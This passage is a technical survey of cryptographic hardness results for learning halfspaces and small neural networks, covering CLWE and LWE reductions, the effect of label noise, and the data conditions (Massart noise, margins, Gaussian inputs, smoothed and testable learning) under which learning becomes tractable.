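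The quantum step lengthens the vectors by a factor of about √d each time, and γ must be large enough to compensate. This requirement is close to necessary, because Bruna and colleagues also gave an algorithm that runs in time about exp(γ²), up to a constant in the exponent. It keeps only the inputs with labels near 0. These lie in thin parallel layers spaced 1/γ apart, so their variance in the direction w differs slightly from 1. For γ = 1/2 the variance is 14% lower, which is easy to measure. For γ = 1 it is lower by 2 parts in 10 million, and for γ = 20 by less than one part in 10³⁴⁰⁰.

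### From whole numbers to Gaussian vectors

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) gave a more direct reduction in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, converting ordinary LWE samples into CLWE samples. They start from a version of LWE in which every entry of the secret is 1 or −1. Earlier work had shown that this version is as hard as the usual one if the secret is long enough.

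Dividing every number by q turns the entries of a into fractions between 0 and 1, and all sums are then modulo 1. Adding a small Gaussian error to each entry fills the gaps between the multiples of 1/q. This increases the error in b only slightly, because the secret's entries are small.

The next step is to turn the uniform entries into Gaussian ones by adding a random whole number to each. Since the secret's entries are whole numbers, this does not change the product modulo 1. For example, if the secret is (1, −1, 1) and a = (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), the product is −0.1, which is 0.9 modulo 1. If a becomes (1.3, −0.2, −0.6), the product is still 0.9 modulo 1. If the whole numbers are chosen with the right probabilities, the new entries are almost exactly Gaussian.

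The last step is to rescale and rotate. A secret with 100 entries of 1 or −1 has length 10. If the Gaussian entries have standard deviation 2, halving them gives a standard Gaussian x, and the label becomes the fractional part of 20(w·x), where w is the secret divided by its length. So d = 100 and γ = 20, as in the earlier example. A random rotation then makes every direction w equally likely.

Bruna and colleagues' theorem turns a fast CLWE algorithm into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, even if the CLWE algorithm is classical. The direct reduction from LWE to CLWE, combined with an earlier reduction from lattice problems to LWE, gives a classical algorithm instead, but only for lattices of dimension about √d.

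The other advantage is that γ can be much smaller. If only k entries of the secret are nonzero, its length is √k, and γ shrinks accordingly. Gupte and colleagues showed that γ can be little more than √(log d) if LWE takes nearly exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than LWE having no polynomial-time algorithm.

### A periodic neuron

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) reduces CLWE to learning a single unit, cos(2πγ(w·x)), which is similar to the periodic functions on which Shamir had shown that gradient training fails. Because cos(2πz) depends only on the fractional part of z, one can replace each CLWE label z with cos(2πz) and get slightly noisy examples of the unit without knowing w.

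We could tell whether the labels came from CLWE or were random by training a learner on some of these examples and testing it on the rest, as with Daniely and Vardi's pseudorandom generators. So when γ is at least 2√d and the labels contain errors of inverse-polynomial size, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than always answering with the average label, whatever form its output takes. The argument works for any periodic function without sudden jumps.

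Song and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns the unit from only on the order of d·log(γ/β) examples, where β is the size of the errors. For d = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.01, d·log(γ/β) is about 760. But the algorithm searches through directions, and its running time is exponential in d·log(γ/β).

### One hidden layer of ReLUs

A network with one hidden layer can imitate a periodic function closely, but the imitation error depends on the input, and the first hardness proofs had to count it as part of the noise. They therefore ruled out only learners that tolerate small errors chosen by an adversary. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* proves hardness with ordinary Gaussian noise. Its authors, Shuchen Li, Ilias Zadik and Manolis Zampetakis, use a zigzag function that a network can compute exactly over a bounded range. With t = γ(w·x), the version that covers t from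 −1 to 1 needs six units:

max(0, t + 1) − 2·max(0, t + 3/4) + 2·max(0, t + 1/4) − 2·max(0, t − 1/4) + 2·max(0, t − 3/4) − max(0, t − 1).

At t = 0 this is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. At t = 1/4 it is 1.25 − 2 + 1 = 0.25, and at t = 3/4 it is 1.75 − 3 + 2 − 1 = −0.25. It repeats with period 1 for t from −R to R and is 0 outside that range. Covering the range requires 4R + 2 hidden units. In the example with γ = 20, t has a standard deviation of 20, so R = 100 covers five standard deviations on each side of 0. The network has 402 hidden units, and only about one input in 1.7 million falls outside the range.

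Applying the zigzag to a CLWE label leaves an error that is small but not Gaussian. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis add much larger Gaussian noise, which effectively hides this error. For 10,000 examples and added noise of size 0.01, they require the CLWE error to be at most 10⁻⁸. They can assume this because CLWE is hard for errors as small as any fixed inverse power of d.

The theorem applies to networks whose number of hidden units grows faster than √(d log d). When the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have Gaussian noise of any inverse-polynomial size, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better on these networks than predicting the average label, unless quantum computers can efficiently find approximately shortest lattice vectors. For the zigzag, predicting the average gives a squared error of 1/48 plus the noise variance.

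This network is much larger than the three-unit network of Blum and Rivest. Its units all have the same hidden direction and differ only in bias and output weight. No program could detect a correlation between the labels and any direction, so a method that looks for useful features one at a time finds none.

### Why the noise matters

If the labels are exact, a fast algorithm exists. It is related to Gaussian elimination and combines examples so that the fractional parts no longer matter.

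In one dimension, with γ = 20 and w = 1, the inputs 0.37 and 0.52 both have the label 0.4, because 20 · 0.37 = 7.4 and 20 · 0.52 = 10.4. Five times the second input minus seven times the first is 2.60 − 2.59 = 0.01. The same combination of the labels is 2.0 − 2.8 = −0.8, which is 0.2 modulo 1. Since 0.01 is so small, γ · 0.01 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so it must be exactly 0.2. Dividing by 0.01 gives γ = 20.

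In d dimensions, Bruna and colleagues used the LLL algorithm to find integer combinations of d + 1 inputs that sum to nearly zero. Each combination gives a linear equation for w without remainders, and d such equations determine w. Song and colleagues extended the method to the cosine unit, whose output also loses the sign of w·x, and showed that d + 1 examples are enough.

The method multiplies any error in a label by the corresponding coefficient. In the one-dimensional example the coefficients are 5 and 7, so errors of 0.02 can change the result from 0.2 to 0.44. For 101 inputs in 100 dimensions, the coefficients have hundreds of digits. Song and colleagues prove that their method works when the errors are below about exp(−d³), which for d = 100 means labels accurate to more than 400,000 decimal places. Labels stored in the usual 16 digits are far too inaccurate for this method.

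For some error sizes between these extremes, there is no proof in either direction. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis show that even a learner that tolerated errors of only about exp(−√d) would give a much better lattice algorithm than any known. They doubt that a method for still smaller errors would be of much use in statistics, since real labels always contain some noise.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved hardness for networks with two hidden layers without adding noise to the labels. For one hidden layer, there may still be an efficient algorithm, though one very sensitive to noise, that learns every polynomial-size network from exact labels.

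### Halfspaces with arbitrary inputs

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) uses CLWE to prove two hardness theorems for agnostically learning a single halfspace, one for arbitrary inputs and one for Gaussian inputs.

For arbitrary inputs, the reduction keeps only the CLWE samples whose label is close to 0 or close to 1/2, and relabels the first group + and the second −. Along the secret direction w, the + points lie in thin layers at the multiples of 1/γ, and the − points lie halfway between them. If CLWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish either group from ordinary Gaussian samples without knowing w, so none can predict the new labels better than random guessing.

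Yet a halfspace fits these points almost perfectly once we add products of inputs as features. A polynomial in w·x can change sign between each layer and the next, and the sign of a polynomial is a halfspace over products, as in Daniely's proof from random XOR formulas. The only mistakes are on points so far out that the polynomial no longer changes sign between layers. With γ = 20, there are 161 layers between −2 and 2, so a polynomial of degree 160 can correctly classify the points in that range, which are about 95% of the total.

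It follows that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2, even if OPT tends to zero as the dimension grows. Daniely had already proved this assuming that typical random formulas are hard. Tiegel assumes only that finding approximate shortest vectors in a lattice takes nearly exponential time in the worst case. Like Daniely's theorem, Tiegel's is limited in practice by the size of the data points, which have about 10⁷⁴ coordinates with 100 original inputs and degree 160.

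Tiegel's hardness result cannot be extended to much smaller OPT. If OPT is about (log M)/M in M dimensions, the best halfspace classifies every point in a sample of M correctly with probability about 1/M. An algorithm can therefore draw new samples until linear programming finds a halfspace that fits one.

### Halfspaces with Gaussian inputs

That construction discards most of the inputs, so the layers that remain are not Gaussian. To keep the inputs exactly Gaussian, we must keep every sample, as Tiegel's other theorem and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) independently do. The 2023 paper labels a sample + if the fractional part is below 1/2 and − otherwise, which divides the space into alternating bands perpendicular to w.

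No halfspace fits such bands well. Consider the halfspace w·x ≥ 0. On each side, the + bands and − bands nearly cancel, and what remains is a small surplus because the Gaussian density falls slightly from one band to the next. The halfspace is right with probability of about

1/2 + 0.1/γ,

which is 50.5% for γ = 20. If the labels are random instead, every halfspace is right exactly half the time. So a learner that always came within 0.4 percentage points of the best halfspace could distinguish the two cases, and thereby solve CLWE.

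To rule out a larger margin ε, the proof needs a smaller γ, of about 0.1/ε. This is where LWE with sparse secrets comes in. Diakonikolas and colleagues improved the reduction of Gupte and colleagues slightly for this purpose. Assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time, they proved that reaching OPT + ε takes time of at least about

exp(1/ε²),

with a power slightly below 2 in place of the square. The fastest known algorithm takes time d^(O(1/ε²)). Earlier proofs for all algorithms, based on noisy parities, gave only d^(Ω(log(1/ε))). Similar bounds for ReLU regression, where the learner competes with the best single ReLU under squared error, also come from the alternating bands.

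For a fixed ε, exp(1/ε²) is a constant and the algorithm's running time is a fixed power of d. The lower bound exceeds every power of d only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√(log d) as d grows. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore get within 10 percentage points of the best halfspace's accuracy on Gaussian inputs, or within 1, while even 10 is out of reach for arbitrary inputs.

| | Arbitrary inputs | Gaussian inputs |
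|---|---|---|
| Best halfspace in the hard data | almost always right | barely better than guessing |
| What is infeasible | any useful accuracy | a margin ε that shrinks as d grows |
| Reaching OPT + 0.1 | infeasible | polynomial time |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. With ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, and d¹⁰⁰ steps are too many to run. But few people would try to fit a halfspace to the hard Gaussian data, since even the best one classifies only 50.5% of the points correctly. Other algorithms for Gaussian inputs reach error C·OPT + ε, for a constant C, in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, which is a useful guarantee when OPT is small.

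The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues compares two parallel halfspaces with a band between them, so at least one does not pass through the origin. This left open whether halfspaces through the origin are easier. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, showed that they are not. They calculate the advantage of the halfspace w·x ≥ 0 directly by writing the alternating bands as a sum of sine waves, and the first wave alone gives an advantage of the required size. So, under the same LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches OPT + 1/(log d)^c for any c > 1/2.

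Huang and Juba also apply the bands to fairness auditing, where an auditor looks for a group, defined by a halfspace, that receives favourable decisions at a different rate from other people. If decisions follow the bands with γ = 20, people on one side of the hidden hyperplane get a favourable decision 50.5% of the time and those on the other side 49.5%. The largest disparity in this example is very small. No efficient auditor can always find a group with even a small fraction of the largest disparity, even if that fraction shrinks like a fixed power of 1/d.

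### The November 2026 lattice results

All of these theorems depend on lattice problems being hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for some of these problems on structured lattices.

In LWE with 256 unknowns, the lists a for 256 equations contain 65,536 random numbers in total. To save space, designers of encryption systems use one random list and obtain the other 255 by shifting its entries along and changing the sign of any that wrap around. This version is called Ring-LWE. Module-LWE uses a small grid of blocks built this way, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank. The corresponding lattices have the same pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignored this pattern and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic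 ones.

The new algorithm exploits the pattern. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), for blocks of size n and a fixed rank, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A group of cryptographers wrote that statement, and Anthropic had briefed some of them two weeks earlier. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

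The algorithm is not close to practical. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest standardized systems would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The exponent also grows with the rank, which the standards raise to increase security while keeping n at 256. Even so, Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026).

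None of the learning results above assumes anything about structured lattices. Bruna and colleagues assume that approximate shortest vectors are hard to find in arbitrary lattices, and the theorems about periodic neurons and one-hidden-layer networks, as well as Tiegel's, rest on the same assumption. Gupte and colleagues, Diakonikolas and colleagues, and Huang and Juba start from plain LWE, in which every list a is independently random. The older proof by Klivans and Sherstov for intersections of halfspaces also uses arbitrary lattices.

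An algorithm for all lattices would also work on structured ones, which are special cases, but an algorithm that relies on the structure would not work on lattices without it. Such an algorithm therefore would not refute the assumption behind the learning theorems.

Anthropic also reported that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either structured or unstructured lattices using ordinary computers. According to CIRG, other papers in the same collection strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, which it counts as "meaningful evidence" for the security of such systems. A failed search for attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, but this one carries some weight because the same effort succeeded against structured lattices.

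A separate group of attacks on structured lattices runs on ordinary computers and uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. CIRG describes their running time as slightly subexponential. Even an extension to plain LWE would probably not contradict the assumption behind the Gaussian halfspace results, which rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99) or less.

An efficient quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices would be more damaging, because the reduction of Bruna and colleagues turns a fast learner into a quantum lattice algorithm. Their theorem would then give no reason to think that learning is hard, even for ordinary computers. The route through Gupte and colleagues would still give one, because it turns a learner that runs on an ordinary computer into a lattice algorithm that also runs on one. Bruna and colleagues also suggested their theorem as a possible way to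 find quantum algorithms for lattices, since a fast method for learning periodic neurons from noisy Gaussian data would yield one.

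## Conditions on the data that make learning tractable, 1996 to 2026

In each hardness proof, an adversary chooses some part of the problem, such as which labels are wrong, where the points lie or what weights the target network has. Fast algorithms often exist when those choices are restricted.

### Random and bounded noise in the labels

Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala proved in 1996 that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a halfspace through the origin to any accuracy, for every input distribution, even if each training label is flipped independently with the same probability, say 20%.

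This is possible because the noise has a predictable effect on averages. Give a halfspace w the loss (1 − η)|w·x| on a point whose recorded label it gets wrong, and −η|w·x| on a point it gets right. If w agrees with w* at x, the average loss over the noise is

η(1 − η)|w·x| − (1 − η)η|w·x| = 0,

and if they disagree it is

(1 − η)²|w·x| − η²|w·x| = (1 − 2η)|w·x|.

So w* has average loss zero, and every halfspace that mislabels points has a positive average loss. The loss is convex, so gradient descent finds the minimum. Replacing η with a slightly larger constant gives w* a negative loss, which rules out the useless answer w = 0. Progress is slow if nearly all the points lie very close to the hyperplane. Blum and colleagues therefore first modify the data slightly, so that every hyperplane through the origin has a reasonable share of the points at a reasonable distance from it.

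In real data, the rate of label errors varies from item to item. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives human annotation as an example. Under the Massart noise model, each point x has its own unknown probability η(x) of a flipped label, from 0 up to a bound η below one half.

Uneven noise breaks the method above. Suppose η is 20%, every true label is +, and the points form two groups:

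- 30% of the points are at (1, 0), with no noise
- 70% are at (−0.1, 0.01), with 20% noise

The halfspace w = (1, 0) misclassifies the larger group, which adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 to the average loss. The noise-free group contributes 0.3 × (−0.2) × 1 = −0.06, so the total is −0.018. A halfspace through the origin that classifies both groups correctly must have w nearly perpendicular to (1, 0), and its loss is at least −0.006. So the halfspace that minimizes the loss disagrees with 56% of the recorded labels.

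However, that halfspace correctly classifies the points far from its boundary. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) proves that there is always a threshold T such that the halfspace's error is at most η + ε among the points with |w·x| ≥ T. The algorithm accepts the halfspace's predictions for those points, sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest. In the example, it sets aside the group at (1, 0) in the first round and the other group in the second. The result is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region, and its total error is at most η + ε for every input distribution. Before this paper, nobody knew how to reach even 49% error on an OR of input bits with 1% Massart noise. Later work gave a version that outputs a single halfspace.

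The guarantee depends on the worst noise rate, not the average. If 5% of photographs are ambiguous, and annotators mislabel 30% of those and none of the others, the true halfspace disagrees with only 1.5% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees an error of at most 30%.

The 2022 paper shows that if learning with errors (LWE) takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when OPT is almost as small as an inverse power of the dimension. The proof puts the + and − examples in separate layers, as in Tiegel's proof for arbitrary inputs. The small errors in the LWE samples blur the layers, so in narrow zones both labels would be equally likely. Massart noise does not allow this, so the proof removes the − examples from those zones.

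When the data has both Massart noise and inputs uniform on a sphere, polynomial-time algorithms achieve the stronger guarantee of error at most OPT + ε.

### A margin

A data set in the unit ball has margin γ if some halfspace classifies every point correctly and no point is closer than γ to the halfspace's boundary. The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, starts with w = 0 and goes through the points. Whenever w mislabels a point x with label y (1 or −1), the perceptron adds yx to w.

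The number of corrections is at most 1/γ², whatever the dimension. Let w* be the separating direction, with length 1. Each correction increases w·w* by at least γ. It also increases the squared length of w by at most 1, because the correction only happens when yx points away from w. After M corrections we therefore have

γM ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| ≤ √M,

so M ≤ 1/γ². With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections.

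Linear programming can efficiently find a halfspace that fits the data if one exists, so the margin matters more when some labels are wrong. Theorists then ask for a learner whose error is close to the best halfspace's margin error, which counts every point that is misclassified or could be misclassified after moving by γ.

We can compute the margin of a real data set when a halfspace fits it, since finding the widest margin is a convex problem. But a single pair of nearly identical points with different labels brings the margin almost to zero.

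### Gaussian and log-concave inputs

In 2005 Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio gave an algorithm for learning halfspaces with arbitrary label errors and Gaussian inputs. It fits a polynomial p of fixed degree to the labels by minimizing the average of |p(x) − y|, which can be done with a linear program. It then predicts + wherever p(x) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose some polynomial has average distance at most ε from the best halfspace f, which has error OPT. Since |f(x) − y| is 2 when f is wrong and 0 otherwise, its average is 2·OPT. The fitted polynomial p minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|, so it does at least as well as the polynomial near f, and that average is at most 2·OPT + ε. If we draw a threshold t uniformly between −1 and 1 and predict the sign of p(x) − t, the probability of a wrong prediction at x is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The expected error is therefore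 at most OPT + ε/2, so some t achieves this error or lower.

The method uses the Gaussian assumption only to guarantee that a nearby low-degree polynomial exists. For a halfspace, a degree of about 1/ε² is enough, which gives the d^(O(1/ε²)) running time that the lattice-based lower bounds nearly match. For an arbitrary distribution, there may be no such polynomial. The method also works when the input distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Examples are the uniform distribution on any convex body and the exponential distribution.

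Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long showed in 2014 how to avoid the large exponent by accepting a weaker guarantee. For log-concave inputs, scaled so that every direction has the same variance, their algorithm reaches error C·OPT + ε, for some constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Ordinary convex training does badly because a mislabelled point far from the hyperplane has a large effect on the fit. Their algorithm instead starts from a rough halfspace and refits using only the points in a narrow band around its boundary, where no point can have a large effect. It then repeats this with a narrower band around the new boundary.

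Many real inputs are not Gaussian. For example, a feature might record whether a word occurs in a message. If the word occurs in 1% of messages and we rescale the feature to mean 0 and variance 1, the average of its fourth power is 98, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Vision researchers have found since the 1980s that the outputs of simple filters on photographs have much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

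### Small random shifts

*Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) keeps arbitrary labels and nearly arbitrary inputs, but relaxes the standard of success. The learner must come within ε of

opt_σ = the lowest error that any halfspace f achieves when it labels x + σz instead of x,

where z is a fresh Gaussian vector for every point. The training data stay as they are. The shift affects only the halfspace with which we compare the learner, so a halfspace that relies on points lying extremely close to its boundary no longer counts as good.

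Polynomial regression works for this target. Let F(x) be the average of f(x + σz) over the shifts. The probability that the shifted halfspace gets the label y wrong is (1 − y·F(x))/2, so the calculation for Gaussian inputs still applies with F in place of f. While f jumps from −1 to 1 at the hyperplane, F rises gradually over a distance of about σ, so a polynomial of moderate degree can approximate it. The inputs only need to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values in every direction are about as rare as for a Gaussian. For fixed σ and ε, the running time is polynomial in d.

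On the vertex-cover data from 1994, the shifts make it possible to match opt_σ without finding a small vertex cover. For a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges, the best halfspace has weights 1 and −1, and its boundary is only 0.05 from the origin. With σ = 0.1, a shifted copy of the origin lands on the wrong side 31% of the time, as does a shifted copy of any edge point whose edge has only one end in the cover. If there are at least three such edges, this halfspace makes more mistakes on average than the one that labels everything +, which makes 100 mistakes with or without shifts.

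The same theorem covers any rule that depends on only k directions and whose boundary has limited surface area under a Gaussian weighting. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition*, proved that the surface-area condition is unnecessary. They also improved the running time for sub-Gaussian inputs, so that the exponent of d grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of a power of 1/ε. They extended the result to inputs with heavier, exponential tails, though with a much longer running time. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) defines a corresponding random perturbation for inputs of 1s and −1s, where Gaussian shifts make no sense.

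Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a faster algorithm for inputs in the unit ball, and the exponential part of its running time does not depend on d. Bounded data, such as pixel values and yes-or-no features, can be rescaled to fit in the ball, but this also rescales the shift. An image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can have length up to 28, so a shift of σ = 0.1 per pixel becomes about 0.0036, and the running time is exponential in a power of 1/σ. On any real data set, we can get an upper bound on opt_σ by training a halfspace, shifting the test points at random and counting its mistakes.

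### Testing the condition on the data in hand

A guarantee for Gaussian inputs is of little use if we don't know whether the inputs are Gaussian, and in high dimension no test can confirm this from a reasonable number of samples. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan addressed this problem in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) by introducing testable learners, which first run a test on the data. If the test accepts, the learner's error must be within ε of the best halfspace's, whatever the true distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, the test must accept with high probability. Data that are not Gaussian may also pass, as long as the guarantee still holds for them.

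The test can compare the moments of the data with their Gaussian values. Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari explained in 2023 why this is enough. For a halfspace f and Gaussian inputs, there are two low-degree polynomials, one everywhere below f and one everywhere above it, whose average difference is at most ε. That average depends only on the low-order moments, so it is the same for any distribution that shares them. Since f lies between the two polynomials, the lower one is a good approximation to f under that distribution too, and polynomial regression works.

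According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), testable learning of halfspaces with Gaussian inputs takes time n^(Õ(1/ε²)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Learning without the test takes about the same time.

This is the only condition in this section whose definition includes a check on the data. For many data sets, the result of the check is obvious in advance. The word that occurs in 1% of messages fails on its fourth moment, and even a balanced yes-or-no feature has a fourth moment of 1 instead of the Gaussian value of 3.

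Other papers extend the test to other assumptions. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers assumptions about the label noise as well as the inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives certified guarantees for networks when the training and test inputs come from different distributions.

Requiring the learner to test its assumption about the inputs can also make learning harder. If the inputs are known to be Gaussian and the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, it can find a nearly optimal halfspace in time polynomial in n/ε plus (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)), so the exponent of n no longer grows as ε shrinks. The extra term is still impractically large for small ε, with a million digits when ε = 0.1 and the constant is 1. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that such queries do not help in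 general once the learner must also test. If noisy parities of k bits are hard to learn from random examples, they are also hard for a testable learner that can make queries, even though it only has to accept uniformly random bits.

### Intersections of halfspaces

Even without label errors, conditions on the data matter when the target is an AND of two halfspaces, because we don't know which halfspace excludes a negative example. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) notes that whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every distribution is still open.

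Until 2026 nobody had even an algorithm faster than exponential. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives one that takes time

2^(√n·(log n)^O(k))

for any function of k halfspaces and any inputs. For an AND of two halfspaces with weights w₁ and w₂, it draws a random vector g and keeps only the points x where g·x is large. If g happens to lean towards w₁, nearly all the points that remain are on the + side of the first halfspace. Their labels then depend only on the second one, which linear programming can find. A random g leans far enough with probability of about 2^(−√n), ignoring logarithms, so the algorithm tries about 2^√n vectors. This predicts the labels in a tiny region, and boosting does the rest.

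The logarithms delay the benefit. If the exponent were exactly √n·(log₂ n)², it would be smaller than n only for more than 65,536 dimensions.

Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, learn an intersection of k halfspaces when the data have a margin ρ. Their algorithm draws many + examples and a few − examples, then picks a random halfspace that classifies all of them correctly. If one of the k halfspaces rejects all the − examples drawn, the random halfspace is likely to cut off a useful share of all − examples and almost no + examples. At least one of the k halfspaces rejects 1/k or more of the − examples. In 100 dimensions, with 10 halfspaces and ρ = 0.01, the algorithm draws about 15 − examples, and one halfspace rejects all 15 with probability at least 10⁻¹⁵. About 10¹⁵ attempts are therefore enough, compared with about 10³⁰ steps for an algorithm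 that takes 2ⁿ.

Statistical query algorithms cannot do much better than this when k is about √n. Patel and Vempala also mention a lower bound for proper learners with a margin, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been known to be false since October 2026.

Klivans and Servedio (2004) gave an algorithm that learns an intersection of two halfspaces with margin γ in time d^(O(log(1/γ))). *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to polynomial time when the part of each input that lies in the plane spanned by the two weight vectors is independent of the rest. The algorithm uses third moments to find a direction close to this plane, then slices the space into thin bands perpendicular to that direction. Within a band, only one direction in the plane still varies, and the intersection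 of two halfspaces along a line is an interval. A polynomial of degree 2 can describe an interval, so the labels in each band are easy to learn.

| Target | Condition on the data | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of k halfspaces | none | 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)) | Alman and colleagues |
| AND of k halfspaces | margin ρ | 2^O(√(n·log(1/ρ)·log k)) | Patel and Vempala |
| AND of two halfspaces | margin γ | n^O(log(1/γ)) | Klivans and Servedio |
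| AND of two halfspaces | margin γ, independent parts | polynomial in n and 1/γ | Diakonikolas and colleagues |
| AND of k halfspaces, some labels wrong | margin γ | polynomial in n and k^poly(log k/(γε)) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |

The times in the first four rows omit factors polynomial in 1/ε. Vempala showed in 2010 that an AND of up to about 2^√(log n) halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian and ε is fixed.

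Restricting the halfspaces instead of the data does not help in the same way. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that, assuming LWE takes nearly exponential time, intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn even if each halfspace depends on fewer than log N of the N input bits.

### Gaussian inputs and independent weights

In 2021 Pranjal Awasthi, Alex Tang and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proved that two-layer ReLU networks with random weights can be learned from Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. Neither random weights nor Gaussian inputs are enough alone. Their algorithm works if the weight matrix is non-degenerate, which roughly means that no hidden unit's weight vector is close to a linear combination of the others.

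The method estimates averages of the network's output multiplied by polynomials in the inputs. With Gaussian inputs, these averages reveal the function

c₁(w₁·u)^m + … + cₖ(wₖ·u)^m

for every direction u and several powers m, where the constants cⱼ depend on the unit's output weight and bias. Suppose there are two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constants are 1. For m = 2 the function is u₁² + u₂². The weights (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give exactly the same function, so we can't tell the two networks apart. For m = 4 the first pair gives u₁⁴ + u₂⁴, and the second gives

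u₁⁴/2 + 3u₁²u₂² + u₂⁴/2.

So the fourth power distinguishes them. In general, if the weight vectors are linearly independent, only one set of directions fits, and tensor decomposition, a standard method, finds it quickly.

The hard networks with Gaussian inputs violate this condition because the weight vectors of their many hidden units span only a few dimensions, or even one. Adding a little random noise to the weights makes these vectors linearly independent, at least if there are no more hidden units than input dimensions.

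Two-layer networks can be learned in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian and the weight matrix is non-degenerate. Amit Daniely, Nathan Srebro and Gal Vardi showed in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that these conditions are not enough for three-layer ReLU networks. If local pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such networks from Gaussian inputs, even when an adversary's choice of network is perturbed by adding random Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, which makes the weight matrices non-degenerate.

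They also showed that two-layer networks with noisy weights are hard to learn if the inputs are random bits, each 1 with some fixed probability, plus Gaussian noise. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues therefore depends on the exact shape of the Gaussian. The weight condition is also difficult to check in practice because it concerns the network that produced the labels, and for photographs or medical records there is no such network to inspect.

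### Examples that show the steps

Another approach is to keep the same target and give the learner better data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model of how language models write out intermediate steps before an answer. A fixed rule reads the last d bits of a string and appends one more bit. This repeats T times, and the final bit is the answer. In the simplest version, the rule is a halfspace.

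Take d = 3 and let the rule output 1 when w₁p + w₂q + w₃r + b ≥ 0, where p, q and r are the last three bits. With w = (1, 1, −1) and b = −0.5, the input 110 gives first 1, then 0 (from 101), then 1 (from 010). A learner that sees all three new bits gets three linear inequalities:

w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0
w₁ + w₃ + b < 0
w₂ + b ≥ 0

Linear programming solves these inequalities, so learning takes polynomial time. A learner that is given only the input 110 and the answer 1 has to consider four possible settings of the two missing bits, each with its own inequalities. With 50 missing bits, each example has about 10¹⁵ possible settings.

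Joshi and colleagues proved that when the training data omit the intermediate steps, no polynomial-time learner can do better than guessing by a constant amount, assuming that threshold networks of some fixed depth are hard to learn. By Kearns and Valiant's argument, this assumption holds if RSA is secure. Joshi and colleagues' proof converts each such network into a single halfspace, applied repeatedly, that computes the network's units one after another.

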